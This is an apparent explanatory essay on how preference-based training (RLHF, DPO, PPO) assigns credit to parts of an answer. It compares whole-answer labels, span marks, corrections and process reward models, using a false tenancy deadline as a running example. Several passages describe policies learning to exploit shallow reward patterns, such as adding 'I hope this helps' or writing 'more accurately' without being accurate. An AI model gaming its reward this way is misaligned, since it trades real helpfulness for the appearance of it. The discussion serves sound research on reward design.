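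DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF-V* that DPO scores an answer by the likelihood of the whole text and treats all segments equally. At the start of training, the annotator's label pushes up the probability of every token in A with weight $\beta/2$ and pushes down the probability of every token in B with the same weight. B gives the correct deadline, so the label promotes the incorrect "ten" in A and suppresses the correct "thirty" in B.

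### How the cause can emerge from many answers

A single update can move the probability of a deadline in the wrong direction even if the average update is right. The expectation in the formula covers every answer the policy might write. If answers that continue with "ten" score worse on average than answers that continue differently from the same point, the updates will lower the probability of "ten" in the long run. But the updates are noisy because warmth, length and advice also vary from answer to answer.

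A textbook sample-size calculation gives an idea of the scale. As an illustration, let the false deadline lower an answer's score by $\delta = 0.5$, and let all the other differences between answers have a standard deviation of $s = 1$. A conventional test, with 5% significance and 80% power, needs this many answers of each kind:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 63$$

So 63 answers with the error and 63 without would usually be enough to detect its effect. The number depends heavily on the circumstances:

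| Circumstances | Answers with the error | Answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 63 | 63 |
| The error costs 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 252 | 252 |
| Only 5% of answers contain the error | 33 | 628 |
| The developers test 1,000 possible causes at once | 192 | 192 |
| The error and a warm opening have a correlation of 0.9 | about 330 | about 330 |
| An annotator chooses within each pair instead of scoring | about 240 | about 240 |

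These numbers are not predictions, because training does not run significance tests and a network pools evidence from different questions. Still, most of them are small, and testing a thousand possible causes only triples the data required. Once a reward model exists, it can score hundreds of the policy's answers without using any more human time. Most of the human time is needed earlier, when the reward model has to learn from people's choices that false deadlines are bad.

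More data does not help in two situations. If warm openings appear in every answer with a false deadline and in no other answers, the labels cannot be used to separate the effects of the two features. If annotators let the error pass, as the tenant's annotator did, $\delta$ is zero and no number of answers is enough.

### Credit that reaches the wrong feature

Yu and colleagues worked on models that describe images, which often mention objects that are not there. They divide the difference $Y$ between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three factors:

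$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people preferred, such as being truthful or helpful. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. $Y_s$ is a shallow pattern, such as heavier use of certain words, that accompanies the preferred answers but did not affect the judgment. A label shows only which answer won, so the factor responsible has to be inferred during training.

Differences in wording make the signal harder to detect. Answer A suggests asking for "a list of deductions", and another answer might suggest asking for "an itemised statement". Nobody prefers one phrase to the other, so the difference cancels out over many labels, but until then it adds to the noise. In the calculation above, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 would quadruple the number of answers needed.

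Shortcuts do not cancel out across comparisons. If two models wrote the answers in a preference dataset and the better one habitually ended with "I hope this helps," the chosen answers would contain the phrase more often, even though no annotator cared about it. A reward model could then fit the labels better by rewarding the phrase, and training would push the policy to add it, which is easier than giving better advice. Yu and colleagues warn that credit misplaced in this way leads models to exploit trivial rewards. Annotators' own taste for features such as length creates more shortcuts.

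The three-way division is a way of thinking about preferences. Yu and colleagues do not estimate how large each factor is, and real differences may not be a simple sum of the three. The boundary between factors also depends on the dataset. In one comparison, the tenant's false deadline is an accident that came with a kind answer. But if the kinder answers in the dataset are usually also less careful, false deadlines become a pattern among the preferred answers, and the reward model may learn to favour them. Yu and colleagues respond by having people correct the faulty segments themselves.

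### Inferring credit without asking anyone

Developers would rather not pay for such corrections, and several techniques estimate each token's share of the reward from the labels they already have. PPO normally includes one. Alongside the policy it trains a value model, which predicts the final score from the text written so far. A token's credit is then the change in the prediction when the policy adds it:

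$$A_t = V(x, y_{\leq t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Here is how this could work for the tenant, with each part of the answer treated as one step:

| Text so far | Predicted final score | Credit for the new part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | |
| Sympathetic opening | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Letter and photographs | 1.5 | +0.7 |
| False deadline | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The credits still add up to 1.0, but the false deadline now gets negative credit. In practice, PPO also counts changes in the prediction later in the answer, and a setting called $\lambda$ controls how much weight they get. At $\lambda = 0$, the letter and photographs get the 0.7 in the table. At $\lambda = 1$, they get the final score minus the prediction just before them, or only 0.2, because the later error counts against them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that relying on the next prediction brings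 in the value model's mistakes, while waiting for the final score brings in more noise.

The value model learns from the reward model's scores, and the reward model learned from the annotators' choices. If none of those choices reflected the law on deposits, the value model's prediction stays at 1.5 after the sentence with the false deadline, and that sentence gets zero credit. A value model can assign a penalty to the right part of an answer only if the reward model applies that penalty. Some developers instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO that compares several answers to the same question and doesn't train a value model. *Know When to Stop* (2026) notes that standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit.

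One could also read the reward model's output partway through an answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that this output is close to meaningless in ordinary reward models, which are trained to score only the last token. Seven models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters picked the preferred one of two complete answers 84–94% of the time, but only 48–60% of the time when given just the first half of each answer.

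Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the second half of an answer also matters. But Nikulkov raised the half-way accuracy to 58–89% with the same labels, mostly without reducing accuracy on complete answers. He added two terms to the training loss, one to keep each intermediate score close to the final one and another to keep neighbouring scores close together. In one demonstration, a model listed the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 belonged. The new reward model's score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers proved correct.

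Other methods take a reward that already exists and redistribute it:

- *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates each token's influence on the reward for a reasoning step, then adjusts the token's reward in proportion. It keeps the step's own reward as a baseline, so that a few bad estimates cannot dominate training.
- *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, concentrates positive credit on tokens that depend on both the image and the question. Every token in a disfavoured answer still receives the full penalty. Under such a rule, the correct "thirty" in answer B would have no protection.
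- *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) derives its weights from the reward model's gradients. When an answer corrected "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", the word "accurately" in "or more accurately" received a very high weight.

The last example offers limited reassurance because a policy could learn to write the phrase "more accurately" without becoming more accurate. The four excerpts illustrate the method but don't establish how often it assigns its weights correctly.

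*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* uses extra information to divide the reward among tokens. It runs the model over the same answer twice, once with the material that a checking program used and once without it, and gives more of the reward to the tokens whose predictions change most. In one example, a model queried a nonexistent table called "telefone", and the penalty fell mainly on that name and the selected columns. Locating the error this way required comparing the query with a reference, which a preference label does not include.

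### Token rewards inside DPO

DPO seems to offer token-level credit for free. Its reward for an answer is a logarithm of probabilities, so it splits into one term for each token, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) sets out:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t} \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

A token has a positive reward if training made it more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the probability of "ten" in the false deadline from 0.4 to 0.6, that token gets a reward of about 0.04.

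Training constrains only the sum of the credits for an answer's parts. A's total of 1.0 could consist of 0.8 for the opening, 0.7 for the advice and −0.5 for the deadline, or of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The DPO loss for the annotator's label is the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues call such credits "weakly identified" and warn that they may capture formatting or other accidental correlates of success.

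Some evidence suggests that DPO does better than this. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports that Rafailov and colleagues observed localised credit in models trained with DPO, meaning that the changes in probability were concentrated on the relevant tokens. This is possible because the network must fit many labels at once, and other pairs rule out some ways of dividing a total among tokens. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of answers for which DPO's token rewards were imprecise, while a modified version rewarded the critical tokens and penalised the wrong ones. Neither observation establishes how often DPO credits the right tokens.

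*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) raises a more theoretical worry. DPO's reward depends on the specific tokens in an answer, whereas an ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the answer's meaning. Training can therefore lower DPO's reward for an answer that means the same as a preferred one but uses different words. For example, if annotators preferred an answer that says "thirty days", the increase in reward might not carry over to one that says "a month".

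### Comparing inferred credit with marked errors

Researchers can test inferred credit against human judgment with ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared the whole solution correct, and a model has to do the same. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the main score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A model that located 30% of the errors and accepted 90% of the correct solutions would score 45, while one that accepted every solution would score 0.

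Nikulkov reports these results:

| Reward model | Labels it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion parameters | Each step of a solution | 78.3 |
| Nikulkov's method, mathematical training data | Whole solutions | 44.9 |
| DPO-style token rewards | Whole solutions | 43.2 |
| ABC, a reward redistribution method | Whole solutions | 24.7 |

The comparison exaggerates the value of step labels because the top-scoring model is nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter models below it. Better use of whole-solution labels also closes part of the gap. Gao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict eventual success from every point in a solution. It scored 39.1, compared with 27.8 and 25.4 for two methods that constrain only the total. Even so, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain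 particularly important for locating errors. In its tests, a model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low.

These scores come from mathematics, where errors can usually be pinpointed and don't depend on taste. The warmth of answer A may be spread over several sentences, and two readers could reasonably mark different ones. A model with a high ProcessBench score might therefore not credit the parts of a chat answer that readers liked.

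Locating errors does not always require labels on steps. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores for general language models used to check the solutions for mistakes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. These models can find a wrong step because they have learned mathematics. A model that had learned landlord and tenant law could likewise flag the ten-day deadline, but the information would come from the model, not from the annotator who chose A.

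### Whether coarse feedback has to be harder to learn from

A single label for a whole answer does not show which part of the answer caused the preference. Critics who call this limit structural suggest that more data or better algorithms could not make up for it. Theorists have tested a version of that claim by asking how much more data a learner needs when its feedback is coarse.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) conclude in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that learning from preferences is only slightly harder than learning from numerical rewards. Their procedure keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. To score a new answer, it checks whether these functions roughly agree. If they do, it uses their score; otherwise, people compare the answer with a fixed reference answer many times, and the share of comparisons the new answer wins determines its score.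 Training takes no more episodes than it would with numerical rewards, and the number of human comparisons does not grow with the number of episodes.

This result concerns the difference between a choice and a number, so it says little about location. With complete answers, the underlying algorithm still learns from one reward for each. The proof also requires conditions that ordinary annotation does not meet:

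- The set of candidate reward functions has to include the true one.
- People have to compare the same pair repeatedly, whereas most datasets have one label for each pair.
- The developers have to know the curve that relates score gaps to choices. If the curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify even when there are only two candidate curves.
- The curve must never be flat, which rules out annotators who make no errors.

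The last condition also affects the bound on the number of comparisons, which grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve. For the Bradley–Terry model, widening the largest possible score gap from 1 to 5 multiplies that term by about 875, because choices between very unequal answers are predictable. Wang, Liu and Jin acknowledge that assuming a single underlying reward is a strong restriction, since experiments have found people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

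In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare a learner that sees the reward for every step with one that sees only the total. They prove that learning from totals is no harder, apart from factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, and extend the result to preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their bound allows the amount of data to grow with the cube of the number of steps. They suggest that any practical advantage of stepwise feedback probably comes from the algorithms. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an advantage of about 8% in one early experiment with human labels on mathematical reasoning.

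The proof depends on different answers reaching the same situation by different routes. Suppose a reward model scores a sympathetic opening 0.5 too high and a false deadline 0.5 too low. The two errors cancel in any answer that contains both, so the total looks right. If another answer reaches the same point through a curt opening and then states the false deadline, the errors no longer cancel and the total is wrong. If enough answers overlap in this way, a reward model that gets the totals right must also score the parts nearly correctly.

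Such crossings occur in robotics and board games, where different paths can lead to the same position. A language model's situation at each token is all the text so far, so two answers with different openings never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO. The theorem requires the data to cover whatever the trained policy will do, and for text that means covering complete answers. If the trained policy is 10% more likely than the starting model to write each of answer A's 120 tokens, it is $1.1^{120}$, or about 93,000, times as likely to write A. When the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the corresponding ratio is only 1.1.

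Real reward models can still learn which parts of an answer influenced its label because they generalise. A network can treat "within ten days" as much the same claim after a warm opening as after a curt one, so it can compare the claim across contexts even though the formal description of text rules this out. The ProcessBench scores suggest that networks often generalise incorrectly.

Stepwise feedback can have a real advantage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studies a learner that gathers its own data during training. It again finds that totals or preferences are enough when a suitable coverage condition holds. But it also gives a two-step problem in which the data needed from totals grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while the data needed from stepwise rewards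 grows only with the square of that number. With 20 features, and ignoring constants and the required accuracy, the learner would need about 485 million samples with totals and 400 with stepwise rewards.

A single label therefore never shows which part of an answer caused it, but with a whole dataset, the difficulty of locating the cause ranges from negligible to prohibitive. These theorems also assume that the feedback reflects the true value of every step, with at most random error, and an annotator who doesn't know the law cannot provide such feedback.

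## Feedback on parts of an answer

Asking the annotator is the most direct way to find out which part of answer A earned its label. She can mark the text, correct it or comment on it, so developers don't have to infer the cause from thousands of whole-answer labels. Schemes that collect this feedback differ mainly in how they use a mark. Some turn it into a number that counts towards the policy's reward at that point in the answer. Others use it to guide a rewrite, which then forms a preference pair with the original.

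### A reward for each kind of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers to factual questions. Each worker saw a question, Wikipedia passages with the relevant facts, a reference answer written by a person, and one answer from T5-large, a small language model. The worker highlighted every faulty stretch, keeping it as short as possible, and gave the type of error. For training, the researchers grouped the errors into three categories:

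- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- claims that the passages contradict or do not support
- missing information, which workers could report only for the answer as a whole

A separate reward model learned to detect each category. The first judges every sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons), the second every sentence, and the third the complete answer. During PPO training, the token at position $t$ receives

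$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends for category $k$, and $w_k$ is that category's weight. The first two models give +1 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one, and the three weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

In the tenant's case, the sentence "The landlord must pay within ten days." would gain 0.3 for relevance and lose 0.5 for the false claim, giving a net reward of −0.2 at the full stop. PPO passes a reward back to earlier tokens, and Wu and colleagues reduced it by 5% for each token further back. Ignoring the value model's predictions, "ten" would get 90% of that −0.2, and a word in the sympathetic opening 100 tokens earlier would get less than 1%.

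Under these weights, a true but irrelevant sentence without commas gains 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, so padding can still raise the total reward. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, answers grew 46% longer, and the share of sentences that the factual reward model accepted rose from 76% to 86%. Without a relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages.

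Wu and colleagues also had the same workers choose between whole answers, and trained another model on those choices. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer factual and relevance errors in the answers of the model trained on marked errors. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Overall quality was closer, with workers preferring its answer in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the other model's in 24.5% (49 answers). A gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten, so the evidence that people liked its answers better is weak.

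A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of location. The researchers trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, using rewards from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. In one version the detector scored only the complete text, while in the other it scored the text after each sentence, and each sentence's reward was the change in score it caused. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with the sentence scores. Both versions used the same detector, so better judgments cannot explain the difference, but the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version.

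### Corrected answers as preference pairs

Yu and colleagues gave annotators about 1,400 answers from a model that describes images and had them find and rewrite the segments that did not match the picture. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, most often to objects, positions or numbers. The corrected version became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. The two versions differ only where the annotator made corrections, so the model cannot learn to get a high reward by using a habitual closing phrase.

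The researchers also changed DPO's score for an answer to a weighted average of log-probabilities, in which each corrected token counts $\gamma = 5$ times as much as an unchanged one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

where $N$ is the sum of the weights.

The headline result is a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, which are descriptions of things the picture does not show. This is a relative figure and covers only objects: the share of answers with such an error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. For errors of all types, people who checked 146 answers from each model found these rates:

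| Training | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% |
| Extra training on an existing set of questions about images | 65.1% |
| The same, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 57.5% |
| The same, then weighted DPO on the corrections | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came from extra training that used none of the corrections. The special weighting accounts for only two percentage points, or three answers out of 146, probably because ordinary DPO already concentrates on the corrected words when the rest of the text is identical.

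Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrections reduced errors about as much as 2,200 whole-answer labels from another project. The two datasets came from different teams, so the format of the feedback may not explain all of the difference.

### Marked spans and stepwise rewrites

Correcting text takes skill and effort. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people only mark the spans (stretches of text within an answer) that they liked and disliked, and the model does the rewriting.

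The questions were deliberately demanding. GPT-4.1 invented them to go with Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and papers about AI, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each with the document in front of it. In a pilot, three annotators marked 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy." Four new annotators then did the following for each pair of answers:

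1. They highlighted the spans they liked or disliked.
2. They ticked the reasons for each mark and could add a comment.
3. They chose the better answer and explained the choice briefly.

The resulting dataset covers 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones. The annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in total, or roughly 79 words per span, which would cover most of answer A.

Llama was then given the source document and all of the annotator's marks and reasons, and revised each of its answers step by step. It had to work from left to right and fix exactly one disliked span per step. An automatic check rejected sequences in which a step changed several places at once. Each revision became the preferred answer in a pair with the version just before it.

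Suppose an annotator applies this scheme to answer A in the tenant example, with the statute in front of her. She might mark "photographs of the flat" as lacking useful detail and "within ten days" as factually wrong.

| Version | Change from the version before |
|---|---|
| $A^0$ | The original answer |
| $A^1$ | "photographs of the flat" becomes "dated photographs of each room" |
| $A^2$ | "within ten days" becomes "within thirty days" |

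Training uses the preferences $A^1$ over $A^0$ and $A^2$ over $A^1$. In the second pair, every token before "ten" is the same in both versions and has the same context, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO formula. The update therefore neither rewards nor penalises the sympathetic opening, and it favours "thirty" over "ten" where the versions differ. The original label for the whole of A instead raised the probability of "ten".

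An annotator without the statute might not mark the false deadline. The deadline would then be the same in all versions, so the policy would learn nothing about it from the preference pairs. However, the researchers trained the model to imitate the finished rewrites before preference training, and this step would reinforce the false deadline.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and compared the resulting models' answers. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 on 138 prompts. The results are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a higher rating means more wins:

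| Training data | Rating from people | Rating from the GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two sampled answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

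The 169-point gap between neighbouring versions and ordinary choices means that people would prefer the answer from the model trained on neighbouring versions about 73% of the time. Because there were so few human comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, or about 51% to 81%. The advantage was larger and more certain when GPT-4 judged the answers.

Rewriting step by step scored only 22 points higher than full rewrites, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons and is not statistically significant. A developer could therefore ask for one complete revision instead.

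The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the human marks. Language models can often improve a draft when simply asked to, and no model in the comparison learned from answers that Llama had revised without the marks. CH-Wang and colleagues leave machine-written marks to later work.

They also point out that nobody checked whether each intermediate version was better than the last. A half-revised answer might have an inconsistent style and be worse than the original. Ordinary DPO could fail catastrophically on pairs of neighbouring versions, and a variant suited to pairs that differ only slightly gave the best results. All the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, so the method may help the far stronger models of 2026 less.

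### Turning comments into rewards

A written comment can contain both the location of a fault and the reason for it, but PPO needs numbers. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a way to convert comments into numbers. For most of the experiments, GPT-4o wrote the comments. It reasoned about an answer, wrote a critique, and quoted the spans it had praised or faulted. A reward model learned to produce the same kind of output for new answers.

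Every token in a praised span gets a reward of +1, every token in a faulted span gets −1, and the rest get 0. Before PPO's further adjustments, the update is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \delta_t \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

A critique that faulted only "within ten days" would lower the probability of those three tokens and leave the others alone.

Wang and colleagues tested variations of the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the word sequence of a summary matches that of one written by a person:

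| Training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.195 |
| A label on every token | 0.196 |
| Spans, with more weight on nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| Spans, with more weight on early tokens | 0.253 |
| A reward for each step | 0.254 |
| One score for the whole summary (PPO) | 0.262 |
| Spans chosen without prior reasoning | 0.275 |
| Spans from human feedback | 0.286 |
| Spans chosen after reasoning | **0.291** |

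Labelling every token produced the densest feedback but almost no improvement over supervised training. Under this scheme, GPT-4o labelled about 70% of tokens as positive or negative, mostly verbs and function words that had little to do with quality. With spans, it labelled about 30%. The experiment shows that asking for a label on every word can produce many meaningless labels, which add noise to training. It does not rule out accurate rewards on every token.

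Rewarding spans helps only if the judgments about them are sound, and it can do worse than using a single score. On programming tasks, the full method solved 66.1% of problems on average, ordinary PPO solved 62.5%, and the method with spans chosen without prior reasoning solved 59.2%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the scores were 34.7, 32.4 and 28.6, respectively.

On general questions, GPT-4o had faulted only 46% of the tokens that the reward model faulted, and the reward model faulted only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had faulted. People who checked samples of the annotations still judged 82% to 94% of them correct, depending on the task. Checking a highlighted span is easier than finding one, so this range is weak evidence about the faults that the model missed.

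### Step labels and scoring rubrics

In mathematics, the natural unit of feedback is a step. People can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, as they did for the public dataset PRM800K. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* cites studies in which such labels improved generalisation. It adds that counting only correct final answers will miss improvements in the reasoning.

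Step labels are harder to use where an answer has no clear steps. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding each step did slightly worse than giving the whole answer a single score, both for summaries and for code. They didn't test the method on general questions because those answers lack explicit reasoning steps and annotation would have used six to eight times as many tokens. The tenant's answer also lacks clear steps. Its advice about photographs doesn't depend on the deadline, so a mistake about one doesn't invalidate the other.

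A scoring rubric divides the judgment by quality, such as accuracy or tone, instead of by position in the answer. Annotators follow written criteria and score each quality separately. According to the survey, such detailed guidelines are meant to make annotators more consistent. If answer A got 5 out of 5 for tone and 2 for accuracy, the developers would know that something in it was false but not which sentence. The survey also warns that developers often merge such scores into a single reward. With equal weights, A would get 3.5, the same as an answer that was mediocre in both respects.

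### What localised feedback costs

Both studies that timed human annotators conclude that marking text takes little more time than choosing an answer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, either task took about six minutes per question, compared with about fifteen minutes to write an answer. But workers marked and corrected only one answer in the marking task, while in the choosing task they compared all six pairs of four answers. Choosing therefore covered four times as many answers in the same time.

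Annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues took 455 seconds to mark and compare two answers and 419 seconds to compare them without marking. Marking added only 36 seconds because the annotators had to read two long answers carefully anyway. One marked pair also yields 10.4 training pairs on average, so each training pair takes less than a ninth of the annotation time. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against just counting pairs, since they may not all be equally useful for training. In their results, 1,303 neighbouring pairs did only slightly better than 277.

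This kind of feedback also takes preparation. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 submissions to a qualification test to select 15 workers, and then kept monitoring their work. CH-Wang and colleagues built their checklist for answers based on a document, and expect advice, tutoring or therapy to need a different one. The extra computing is modest by comparison. Training took about 1% longer for Wu and colleagues' question answering, and each step took 9–11% longer for the method that turns comments into rewards.

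Annotations cost even less when a model produces them. GPT-4o annotated all three of Wang and colleagues' datasets for $72.65. As with any AI feedback, these annotations reflect GPT-4o's judgment, so a developer who wants to know what readers think still has to pay readers for their feedback.

### Whether annotators mark the same words

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and they disagree much more about where the faults are. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators showed moderate agreement on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but negligible agreement on exact spans and reasons.

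Work on evaluating text has produced similar results. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares the errors that two groups of people marked in the same summaries, using F1, which combines the share of each group's marks that the other group matched. F1 was between 0.28 and 0.34 when marks only had to overlap, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement on the type of translation error never exceeded 0.36, whether the annotators were people or models.

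Annotators disagree partly because some mark more than others. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), three annotators marked signs of poor machine-written prose, averaging about 3, 5 and 10 spans per text. Even if the third annotator had marked every span the first did, the F1 score between them would be only about 0.46.

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that such figures do not show that annotators actively disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark everything. An annotator might well accept a colleague's mark that she had not made. This is plausible, and it means developers should not treat unmarked text as approved.

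Differences over where an error starts and ends explain more of the disagreement. One annotator might highlight "ten" and another the whole eight-token sentence around it. They agree about the error, but their token-level F1 is 0.22. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on boundaries and solved much of the problem by using larger units. Two workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was incomplete. About half of the sub-sentences in the training data contained an error, so workers marking at random would have agreed about half the time. The 83% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66, which is higher than in many whole-answer comparisons.

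Agreement can also be good when annotators don't choose the spans themselves. In *SpanUQ* (2026), five people judged whether 2,000 pre-marked spans were factually correct and had to give a reference for every verdict. Their verdicts matched an automatic system's 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Both figures measure agreement between people and a machine, not among people, and factual accuracy is easier to settle than taste.

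How much the boundaries of a highlighted span matter depends on how the developers use the span. If every token in it gets −1, highlighting the whole sentence imposes eight times the total penalty of highlighting only "ten", and also penalises "landlord". Wu and colleagues' sentence reward gives the same penalty in both cases. The boundaries matter least in the rewriting scheme, because the model may edit text outside them.

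### Whether a mark shows what moved the reader

Annotators can point to words they dislike, but those words may not have caused their choice. CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to imagine directing someone else's attention to the fact that they liked or disliked a span. This is a good way to get marks that another person can use, but it asks annotators to explain their reaction more than to record it.

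The order of the tasks adds to the problem, because the marks may have influenced the choice as well as explained it. The annotators marked the spans first and were then told to think about their marks and choose an answer. An annotator who had just faulted four passages in A and one in B had a reason to choose B that she might not have had after an ordinary reading.

Annotators also marked 4.7 disliked spans per answer but only 0.5 liked ones. The tenant's annotator chose A largely because its opening put her in a good mood, and annotators seldom marked reactions of this kind. Gaze and other signals recorded while she read might show where she slowed down without anyone having to ask her, but they would not show why.

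A direct test of whether annotators mark their real reasons would change only the marked words and ask the same annotator to choose again. If she had marked "within ten days" in A as her reason for preferring B, correcting the deadline should make her more likely to choose A, and changing an unmarked sentence should affect her choice less. Neither CH-Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a test. The training results show that marks can be useful, but they could be useful even if annotators were often wrong about their own reasons, because a false deadline needs correcting whether or not it affected anyone's choice.

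### Faults without a location

Suppose answer A never mentions that the tenant can take the landlord to court. This may be its most serious fault, but there are no words to highlight. Omissions are common, and workers in Wu and colleagues' study found missing information in 75% of answers. The workers marked it in the source passages instead, and the model received the reward for completeness only at the end of the answer. This method needs a reference text that contains everything a good answer should include.

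Marking a span as poor because the answer omitted something can do harm. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary left out a character's fear that a publisher might reject his manuscript. The annotation lists "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor spans. The critique doesn't fault either phrase, but each of their tokens would get −1. Training would discourage these phrases without directly encouraging the policy to mention the fear.

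Tone is also difficult, because no single word makes answer B sound official. One annotator might mark the first sentence, another the whole text and a third nothing. To allow for this, CH-Wang and colleagues also ask annotators what they liked or disliked about each answer as a whole, but they build their training pairs only from the disliked spans.

Those pairs would be especially poor at capturing preferences about structure. If the tenant most needs to know the deadline, it should come at the top of the answer. Moving it there means deleting a sentence in one place and inserting it in another, and the automatic check rejects rewrites that change separate parts of the text in one step. An ordinary choice between the two versions could record the preference for putting the deadline first.

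## Judging once, after reading

The tenant's annotator judged answer A after reading it but before anyone had used it. Her reaction had changed several times as she read. It might have changed again if she had then asked the model about court fees, and again on the eleventh day, when the landlord still hadn't paid and turned out to be within his rights.

These changes happen over seconds, over a conversation, and over the days someone spends acting on the advice. A preference label reduces all three timescales to one choice. Recording the annotator more closely could capture the changes that happen while she reads, but she cannot react to a consequence that hasn't happened yet.

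### The reaction as a curve

Let $v(t)$ be how favourably the annotator feels towards an answer $t$ seconds after she starts reading, and let $T$ be the moment she finishes. A simple model of her choice is that she reduces each curve to one number, $F(v)$, and picks the answer with the larger number. She might use the average of the curve, or only its most intense moment and its end:

$$F_{\text{avg}}(v) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T v(t)\,dt, \qquad F_{\text{peak-end}}(v) = \frac{v_{\text{peak}} + v(T)}{2}$$

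Suppose an excitable annotator and an even-tempered one both read answer A. They spend the same time on each part, and their reactions can range from −5 to 5:

| Part of answer A | Excitable annotator | Even-tempered annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic opening | 4 | 2 |
| Formal letter | 2 | 2 |
| Photographs | 2 | 2 |
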